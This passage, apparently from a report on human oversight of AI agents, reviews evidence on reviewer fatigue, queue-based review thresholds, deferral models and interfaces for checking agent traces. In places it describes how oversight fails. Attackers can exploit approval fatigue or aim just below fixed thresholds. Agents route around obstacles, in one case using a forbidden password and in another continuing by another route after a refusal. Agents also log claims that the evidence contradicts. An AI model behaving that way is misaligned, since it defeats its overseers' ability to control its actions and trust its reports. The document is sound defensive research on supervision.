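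Other results are less alarming. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and American military cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment didn't measure errors of omission. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but this doesn't prove that the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

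Some of the variation probably comes from how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. A screen that requires one click to approve but a written reason to reject could have the same effect.

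### The Claude Code approval experiment

Approval fatigue, in which reviewers approve requests out of habit, may combine several of these mechanisms. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both describe it as a core vulnerability. Attackers could exploit it by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

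Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before most commands. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check would replace these prompts by default for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company.

The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it couldn't cause damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

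| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic doesn't publish the 137 and the 110, but they follow from its other figures. They show that the testers would have added little as a second line of defence. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, about 5%. Blocking every command that either the check or the tester rejected would have raised the total from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

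The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop resembles the fatigue that *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes in its simulations of how often to consult a reviewer.

Ordinary customers reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from the requests themselves, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones. Many users also avoid the small decisions by switching off permission checks, which are off at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions.

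The experiment was large enough, but it has other serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. If so, that difference between testers, rather than fatigue, would explain part of the drop from 17% to 5%.

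A high blocking rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a check that refused every command would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic described that version as arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

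People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Those who decided on each action separately approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for and blocked the rest. An automated reviewer blocked about 6 percentage points fewer, but the difference could be due to chance.

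The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but two of the differences fit the research on rare faults and long periods of monitoring. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of bounds, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many routine ones. Yan's participants also made at most 18 decisions, too few to develop much of a habit. The 13.6% result is therefore better read as a warning about rare dangers in a long run of routine prompts than as the normal success rate of human review.

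### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, writes about industrial plants with automatic controls, but her argument explains why reviewers are so often badly placed to catch rare failures. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator an "arbitrary collection" of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, often with little support. These include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

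An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that the automation has stopped them from practising. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn by seeing the results of their own decisions. Operators usually have to step in because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which the next generation wouldn't have.

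An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A reviewer who logs in from home during an emergency doesn't have that time, so a staffing plan that counts her as fully effective from the moment she connects is probably too optimistic.

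Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, says that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. The monitoring therefore has to be done by an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, it is odd to ask the operator to check those decisions one by one.

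Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. AI agents do something similar when they work around an obstacle. The reviewer then sees a finished task, but may see no sign that the agent used a password it wasn't supposed to use.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. Its account of declining manual skill applies poorly to AI review, because someone who approves invoices doesn't operate equipment by hand. The loss of knowledge is more relevant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who rely on AI systems for long periods lose the critical and technical skills that oversight requires. It cites early studies of declining skills and a number of self-reports, but nobody has yet followed a review team for years to measure the loss.

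### Too little to do

Bainbridge calls the job of a deskilled operator "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual, apparently because they preferred running it themselves to monitoring it.

Monitoring can also be tiring when little happens. Some researchers attribute the vigilance decrement to boredom or wandering thoughts. Others, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, think that making difficult judgments while watching a sparse display uses up mental resources that people can't easily restore. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), therefore advises designers to avoid both overload and underload.

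A manager who responds to every missed error by adding staff can create underload. The alert software in the earlier example produces about 109 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. Each alert takes 10 minutes to check. The table divides the alerts evenly over three eight-hour shifts.

| Reviewers per shift | Alerts each | Real alerts each | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3 | 76% |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 25% |
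| 6 | 6 | 1 every two shifts | 13% |

A second or third reviewer makes sense here, since one person would be too busy and have nobody to cover breaks. With six reviewers, each works for about an hour per shift and rarely sees a real problem. The extra staff give each reviewer longer gaps and less practice, while faults remain just as rare among the alerts.

Putting two people on the same item isn't a reliable solution either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. One was to have two people search together, which didn't help. Two people who judge separately should catch more in principle. If each misses 30% of faults, independently of the other, both miss only 9%. In practice, some faults are hard for everyone, and a second reviewer who can see that the first has approved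 may just agree.

### Which remedies have evidence

Telling people to concentrate doesn't work. Mackworth found that urging his volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect. Wolfe wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that such urging doesn't help people find rare targets either, because they have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search.

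The evidence for breaks is better. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or eliminated the decline in performance in Mackworth's experiments. In a later experiment, people interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes declined much less than people who worked straight through. These were laboratory tasks with lights and dials, so they don't give an ideal schedule for reviewing AI agents. But if half an hour is roughly the limit for pure watching, a role that requires continuous attention needs at least two people taking turns, unless the agent can pause.

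The evidence for rotation and varied work is thinner. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends moving people between tasks, and between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but it is a position paper and didn't test this. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A payments reviewer could process a few invoices from start to finish without the agent, which would preserve her skills and break up the monitoring. The tasks should alternate, because if she has to do both at once, the second becomes a distraction and may cause the overload the team was trying to avoid.

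Reviewers can directly counter automation bias by making their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this step, a "cognitive forcing function", reduced over-reliance. The AI's explanations are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Reviewers who judge first may still benefit from good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which AI improved diagnoses, compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

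This remedy takes time that a small team may not have, since even one more minute per request can greatly lengthen a lone reviewer's queue. A team could ask for an independent judgment only on high-risk items, so that reviewers don't start completing the step without thinking on routine ones. Early evidence also suggests that users prefer systems that don't slow them down in this way.

Training on failures could help reviewers catch rare faults, but its effect depends on the feedback. Wolfe and colleagues made seven attempts to increase detection of rare targets, and only one succeeded. In that one, searchers had short bursts in which targets were common and they got feedback after each answer, then returned to rare targets without feedback. They found more targets but also raised more false alarms. A review team could start a shift with ten old cases, half of them real failures, and go through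 the answers immediately. Nobody knows how long the benefit would last for such a team.

Feedback on the ordinary stream of work has mixed effects. Mackworth found that feedback reduced the vigilance decrement, and *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* also supports giving it periodically. However, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people more reluctant to report rare targets. When faults are rare, nearly all the feedback is that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect anything. Occasional summaries may avoid this, although the evidence on them comes from a single publication. A team could also give feedback on seeded test items, the known faults it plants in the review stream.

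Reviewers also need to practice for failures beyond the known ones. Bainbridge notes that nobody can simulate an unknown fault and recommends teaching general strategies for diagnosis, with simulators that present unexpected events. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work. A review team's training budget therefore should not shrink as the agent becomes more reliable.

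## Choosing what to review when capacity falls

Even a well-trained reviewer has only so many minutes in a shift. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this limit as a simple condition:

V × L ≤ C

When checking every item properly would take more time than reviewers have in a given period, they have to skip some items or check each one less thoroughly. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

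Because queues grow long well before a team reaches 100% utilisation, C should be smaller than the team's total working time. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 customer refunds in an eight-hour shift and each check takes 5 minutes. At 70% utilisation, one reviewer has 336 minutes, enough for 67 checks, and three reviewers can make about 200. Software estimates the risk of each refund:

| Estimated risk | Refunds | Chance that each is wrong | Wrong refunds expected |
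|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Medium | 160 | 1% | 1.6 |
| Low | 800 | 0.1% | 0.8 |

Three reviewers can check all 200 high- and medium-risk refunds, which should include 5.6 of the 6.4 wrong ones. A lone reviewer who checks the 40 high-risk refunds and 27 of the medium-risk ones should see 4.3 wrong refunds, only about a quarter fewer with a third of the staff. She would see 0.4 if she picked 67 at random from all refunds. If she tried to check all 200 high- and medium-risk refunds, she would have 1.7 minutes for each.

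### Six ways to stay within the budget

A short-handed team can reduce the number of items, postpone them or find more reviewer time.

| Measure | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the escalation threshold | Sends fewer items to a person | Medium-risk items go through unchecked |
| Review a random sample | Limits checks to a fixed number | Most faults go through |
| Delay | Moves work to a later shift | The later shift needs spare time |
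| Slow the AI system | Reduces the number of new items | Less work gets done |
| Block a class of actions | Removes those requests from the queue | People who need those actions have to wait |
| Call for help | Adds reviewer time | Helpers take time to arrive and may lack the skills |

The first two measures release actions that nobody has checked, so they suit actions where mistakes would do little harm or be easy to reverse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly lets automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions but keeps human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, that reach outside the organisation, or that the system has low confidence in.

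Delay works only for a temporary shortage. If the lone reviewer holds the other 133 medium-risk refunds until morning, the day team gets 11 hours of extra work, but three reviewers at 70% utilisation have only about 7 hours free between them.

If volume keeps growing, most of these measures only delay overload. Naito calculates that if the review load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years if the remaining load grows at the same rate. The calculation is theoretical and concerns fields where anyone can submit work. In December 2025, for example, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. A company reviewing its own agents is in a better position because it can limit how many it runs.

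### Why a busy reviewer skips more

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out which AI drafts a reviewer should check while other work is waiting. Let π be the probability that a draft contains an error and K the cost of an error that gets through. After *r* minutes of review, the probability that an error remains is πe^(−κr), where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Each minute also delays everything else in the queue, at a cost of θ. The expected cost is then:

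θr + Kπe^(−κr)

When the reviewer starts on a draft, the first moments of checking reduce the expected cost of errors at a rate of κKπ per minute. Checking is worthwhile only if this exceeds θ, so:

Threshold = θ ÷ (κK)

The reviewer should skip drafts below the threshold. For a draft above it, she should continue until another minute would save no more than it costs, which gives:

Review time = ln(π ÷ threshold) ÷ κ

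Here ln is the natural logarithm. When she stops, the remaining risk equals the threshold, so a higher threshold means she skips more drafts and leaves more risk in the ones she checks.

Suppose a wrong refund costs €500 and κ is 0.2, so the reviewer halves the remaining risk every 3.5 minutes. If a minute of delay costs €1 on a quiet shift, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 500), or 1%. If it costs €5 on a busy shift, the threshold is 5%.

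| Chance of an error | Review time on a quiet shift | Review time on a busy shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5 minutes | None |
| 10% | 11.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 30% | 17 minutes | 9 minutes |

In the full model, θ depends on the queue, and the queue depends on how long reviews take. Bartolucci and Vivo look for the value of θ at which the two are consistent. In one example with assumed parameters, risky drafts become more common but the same number of drafts arrive. Utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%, but the review threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, so the reviewer now skips a draft with a 25% chance of an error, which she would previously have checked. Losing a reviewer should usually have a similar effect, because the same work takes up more of the remaining capacity.

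On this account, a reviewer can start skipping risky items without being lazy or careless. Whether the result is acceptable depends on K, and a company that leaves harm to its customers out of K will get a threshold that is too high. The formula also assumes that enough time would reveal any error. If reviewers could never find half of the errors, however long they looked, the threshold would double, because they would catch fewer errors in the same time.

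The threshold should also respond to the AI system's reliability. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) prove that the best threshold rises with the backlog, and that it falls when the system starts making more errors if the added risk outweighs the added congestion. In their simulation of a content moderation desk, the rate of severe errors was 41% with the best fixed threshold, 4.7% with one that followed the queue and 2.5% with one that followed both the queue and the system's reliability. The exact figures may not be reliable, because the paper gives the five reviewers a total capacity of 7.5 tasks a minute, although at 1.2 tasks each they could complete only 6, and it assumes that they never make mistakes.

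If a faulty update arrives on a night with one reviewer, the team has reason to raise the review threshold because it is short-staffed, but also to lower it because the update is faulty. Slowing or stopping the agent is probably better than changing the threshold in either direction.

### When sending everything lets more danger through

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the reviewer's time as scarce but her skill as constant. In the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, each review beyond a certain number makes her less reliable. After ℓ reviews, her probability of catching a dangerous action is:

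r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

In this formula, C is the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. She has a 60% chance of catching one at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

The test set has 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen because they are hard to judge. They range from installing a software package to running a disguised command that deletes files. The author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A language model gave most of the actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and simple rules scored the clear cases. In the simulation, actions below the threshold ran without review and the rest went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore run if its score was too low or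 the tired reviewer missed it.

| Reviews before she tires | Share sent to her at the best setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through when she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Skipping review for about a third of the actions, the lowest-scoring ones, released some dangerous actions immediately. But it also kept the reviewer fresher for the rest, and this benefit outweighed the harm.

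The paper acknowledges that its result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which was not measured in people. If the reviewer never tired, sending her everything would catch the most danger. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break. Testers in the Claude Code experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but fatigue may not be the only reason. The figures of 64% and 72% are therefore not targets for a real review team.

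A separate calculation in the paper ignores fatigue and treats allowing an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. The case for sending less therefore depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which a team could estimate by seeding test items early and late in a shift.

A team also has to agree on what counts as dangerous. When a language model played three kinds of reviewer, the "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" reviewer labelled only 45 safe.

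### Models that learn when to ask

A confidence threshold sends an item to a person whenever the AI system's confidence is low, even if the person is likely to do worse. Learning to defer means training a model to choose between deciding an item itself and passing it to a person, based on which is more likely to be right. If an AI system judges 70% of blurred receipts correctly and the reviewer only 60%, the system should decide those receipts itself.

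*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on each person's workload. Its system, DeCCaF, has one model that makes decisions and another that estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case. A third component assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors within everyone's limit.

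For example, suppose Ana has a 95% chance of correctly judging either a suspected fraud or a duplicate invoice. Ben has a 60% chance with the fraud and 90% with the duplicate. Ana is better at both, but if each has time for one case, she should take the fraud and leave the duplicate to Ben.

DeCCaF's users set the workload limits when they run it, so if Ana is ill, a manager can set her limit to zero without retraining anything. Alves and colleagues warn that some other methods are fragile when staff are missing because they train the decision model together with the deferral rule. The model then specialises in the cases it keeps, and if the reviewers are absent, it has to decide the cases it is worst at. DeCCaF trains the two parts separately to avoid this.

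In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts and artificially generated bank account applications, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The training data included about 2,900 past decisions for each analyst, which a reviewer who makes 40 decisions a shift would need about 73 shifts to produce. DeCCaF also assigns every case to either a person or the AI system, so a team that wanted to hold some cases until a qualified reviewer returned would have to add that option.

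*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy changes during a session. It mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical workload is 50. The paper's system, FALCON, assumes that people improve briefly as they warm up, then get worse as they tire. In one set of tests, simulated reviewers started at 70–90% accuracy, peaked at 80–100% and declined towards 40–50%.

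Because each referral affects how well the reviewer will do later, FALCON plans over the whole session. It may assign a moderately hard item to the AI system to save the reviewer for a harder one. Users set minimum and maximum limits on the reviewer's share of the work, such as 55% and 65%. On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods, however the work was divided between the AI system and the reviewer.

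These reviewers were also simulated. They didn't recover during a session, so the tests can't measure the benefit of breaks. At any given level of fatigue, the reviewers were as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one. A team with too little data for either system could still give difficult items to the people who handle them best and avoid leaving the hardest ones until the end of the shift.

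### What random checks can show

All these methods depend on estimates of risk, and a team that reviews only high-risk items won't find out when the software has scored a dangerous item as safe. Bartolucci and Vivo add that attackers who learn a fixed threshold can aim just below it, and suggest making some checks unpredictable. A team can do this by reserving part of its time for a random sample of the items it would otherwise skip.

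If 1% of outputs are faulty, one random check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that *n* random checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when *n* is 299, so the team needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty output.

| Faulty outputs | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
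| 5% | 59 | 4.9 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives roughly the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one fault. These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every fault she looks at. If she misses 30% of them, as the radiologists did with the cancers added to their normal work, she needs 427 checks instead of 299 at a fault rate of 1%.

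Sampling can reveal a problem, but it removes very few faults. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, a team that checks 299 at random will find about three of them, and the other 97 or so will go through unless the team stops the agent or reviews the whole batch. If all 299 checks are clean, the team can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%, but there could still be dozens of faults among the 10,000 outputs.

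The lone reviewer in the refund example can make 67 checks a shift. If she sets aside seven for random sampling, she needs 43 shifts to reach 299. That pace may be enough to monitor a stable agent, but it is too slow after a bad update. Even if the fault rate jumped to 10%, she would need just over four shifts to reach the 29 checks in the table. The team should sample more after each new version, and should not count checks of the old version as evidence about the new one.

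### When nobody can answer in time

When a request needs a person's decision and nobody is free to make one, *SARC* has the system refuse it by default. For example, the system refuses a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager responds within 600 seconds. The reasoning is that letting unanswered requests go ahead would remove human approval whenever reviewers were overloaded.

Refusal by default limits the backlog because expired requests leave the queue, but it can block a lot of legitimate work. At the desk that receives 24 five-minute requests an hour, a lone reviewer can complete only 12, so the system would refuse at least half. Even with three reviewers, up to about 6% of requests would expire after 10 minutes. *SARC* compares the average wait with the time limit, which can hide these refusals.

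The rule assumes that doing nothing is safer than acting without approval. That is true of most payments, but some actions prevent harm.

| Requested action | Default if nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place a €60,000 order | Refuse | The buyer can submit it again |
| Delete old customer records | Refuse | The deletion may be permanent |
| Block a card that may be stolen | Block it and tell the customer | A thief could keep spending, and staff can lift the block later |
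| Disconnect a laptop that is sending out company files | Disconnect it | Nobody can recall the files, but staff can reconnect the laptop |

For each type of request, the designer should compare the harm from a wrong refusal with the harm from a wrong approval, and consider which mistake staff could reverse. If both could cause serious and permanent harm, there is no safe default, and the agent shouldn't run unless someone can answer in time.

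Refusal can also be dangerous halfway through a task. Suppose an agent switching a customer to a new insurance policy cancels the old one, then asks for permission to start the new one. If nobody answers, the customer is left without insurance. The agent should ask before it cancels anything, so that a refusal leaves the customer with the old policy.

### Actions that must wait for a person

One objection to a threshold that depends on staffing is that the staffing budget then determines how safe the system is. If a company dismisses half of its reviewers, its software will let more actions through unchecked.

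If the review threshold stays fixed when capacity falls, the same number of items goes to fewer people, who have to rush or fall behind. Raising the threshold at least lets the team choose which items to skip, and those items can be logged. But some classes of action should never go through without review just because the team is short of staff.

Wang and Rachev include such a limit in their model, a maximum threshold that may not be exceeded however long the queue becomes. People must review every item above it, which sets their minimum workload. If this workload exceeds the reviewers' capacity in the long run, no threshold within the limit can stop the queue from growing, and the company has to add reviewers or reduce demand.

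In the refund example, the company could require a person to check all 40 high-risk refunds, which takes 200 minutes. The lone reviewer has 336 minutes, so she can check them all and spend the remaining 136 on medium-risk refunds. If other duties leave her only two hours, she can check 24, and the agent has to hold the other 16.

A maximum threshold alone may not be strict enough. Wang and Rachev base theirs on the average expected cost of the unchecked items, and a rare disaster can have little effect on an average. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing €10 million adds only €1 to the expected cost of an action. A company should also list by name the actions that a person must always review, such as deleting backups or giving an agent new permissions.

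These limits resolve only part of the objection. Staffing still determines how many medium-risk items are checked, and a company could set a high maximum to save money. Someone who doesn't control the staffing budget should approve the maximum and the list of protected actions. The log should also record every item that skipped review because of a shortage. If 133 medium-risk refunds go unchecked night after night, the company has in practice lowered its safety standard, and a senior manager should have to approve that or pay for more reviewers.

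## What a reviewer needs to see to judge an item

A reviewer who has picked the right forty refunds to check can still misjudge them if the screen leaves out information she needs. She spends much of her time finding and reading information, so the screen's design affects both how many items a small team can handle and how many errors it catches. A change that lets the team handle more items doesn't always help it catch more errors.

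### The steps of a single review

The reviewer has to notice that an item needs attention, understand what the agent did or wants to do, check it against evidence, decide, act on the decision, and confirm the effect. A screen can fail to support any of these steps.

It can be hard to notice what state a system is in. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people tried out interfaces for agents that operate websites. They watched closely, but at least seven of them lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them. Failure to notice also caused the longest delays in the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell.

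Understanding an item requires situation awareness, which Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose an agent asks to email a file. The reviewer perceives the file name and the recipient. She comprehends that the file contains customers' bank details, and she projects that nobody will be able to get it back once it is sent. If the prompt shows only the file name and the recipient, it supports perception, but she has to rely on memory for comprehension and projection.

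To check an item, a reviewer needs evidence other than the agent's own account. For example, she can check an agent's claim that it has paid a supplier against the bank's record of the payment.

A reviewer's decision depends on the choices available. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "allow" and "deny" as the minimum, and notes that some systems also let the user edit the action before approving it. Even "deny" can be ambiguous. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route complied with the refusals. A screen could offer separate buttons for rejecting one command and ruling out the whole approach.

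When a reviewer approves an action, the system should carry out exactly what she saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each approval to the actual tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes afterwards. The reviewer then needs to see the result. For example, after she clicks a stop button, the interface should show whether the agent has stopped, because a button that turns grey only confirms the click.

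### An overview that stays in place

Many control rooms have an overview display, which always shows the same few measurements in the same places. Operators learn what normal looks like, spot a change at a glance and open a more detailed screen when they need one. The refinery at Milford Haven had no overview display in 1994.

For the agent that pays invoices, an overview could show whether each copy is running, waiting, stopped or in error, how many requests are in the queue, and how much time is left on the most urgent one. The most useful part might be a comparison of the totals approved and paid, like the comparison of liquid in and liquid out that the refinery lacked. If staff have approved invoices worth €39,000 today and the agent has paid out €48,000, the reviewer knows that something is wrong before she opens any payment.

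In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 45.8% of practitioners wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. The record can sit behind the overview, since a reviewer would need it mainly after something has gone wrong.

The idea may not transfer perfectly to AI systems. A few pressure and flow readings can summarise the state of a refinery, but there may be no equivalent for agents that draft contracts one hour and edit databases the next. A lone reviewer may also need a different overview from a full team.

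### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Agents usually leave a trace, a record of their steps that may include reasoning, commands and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to find errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents.

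In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In the finished attempts, the person and the agent together reached the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

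The failed pizza order shows the difference between a claim and evidence. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the basket visible in the browser held two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter presentations by hand and tested them in the second study. With each presentation, participants judged the correctness of three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

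| Design | What it showed | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps as linked boxes | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

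Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, since a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong number. The specification highlighted choices the agent had made without saying so, such as assuming that a museum member would bring no guests. But some participants felt lost because it didn't show the order of events, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs. Each design was also tested on different questions, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty.

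For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the passage or screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

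| | Original interface | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

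The redesign didn't help anyone catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the original interface. Participants who caught an error did so about 15% faster, although with so few people this could be chance. Those who missed an error were more confident in their mistake.

One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. The study may also understate what a better interface can do, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, whichever interface they had.

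### What the saved time is worth

Time is easy to measure, so companies often justify a review tool by the minutes it saves. Suppose a lone reviewer sees 50 wrong outputs a week and misses about 23 of them, the same rate as participants in the third study (11 of every 24). If a new interface makes each review 15% shorter, she can check 18% more items in the same hours.

If those extra items previously went out unchecked, the tool is an improvement, because she now catches about 32 errors a week instead of 27. If the company instead uses the saved time to run more agents, she reviews 59 wrong outputs and misses 27 of them, four more than before, but her productivity report looks the same as in the first case.

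An unsure reviewer may ask a colleague, open the original document or hold a payment until the day team arrives. If the screen makes her more confident without making her more accurate, she is less likely to do any of this, and a night reviewer who works alone has few other safeguards. Before a company reduces a team because a new interface is faster, it should compare how many known errors reviewers catch with the old screen and the new one.

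### What developers check in practice

In practice, people often look at far less than the full trace. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they oversee coding agents. They rarely watched an agent as it worked, and most never set out to read its reasoning. They put more effort into agreeing on a plan beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards.

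Even then, they relied on shortcuts. Some judged the work by the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent most in the programming languages they knew least. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they share a weakness with the flowchart, because a good plan can still lead to bad code. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, the code passed its tests despite the silent defect.

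Developers reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. These accounts come from interviews rather than observation, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked at the researchers' own company. The interviewees also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents work.

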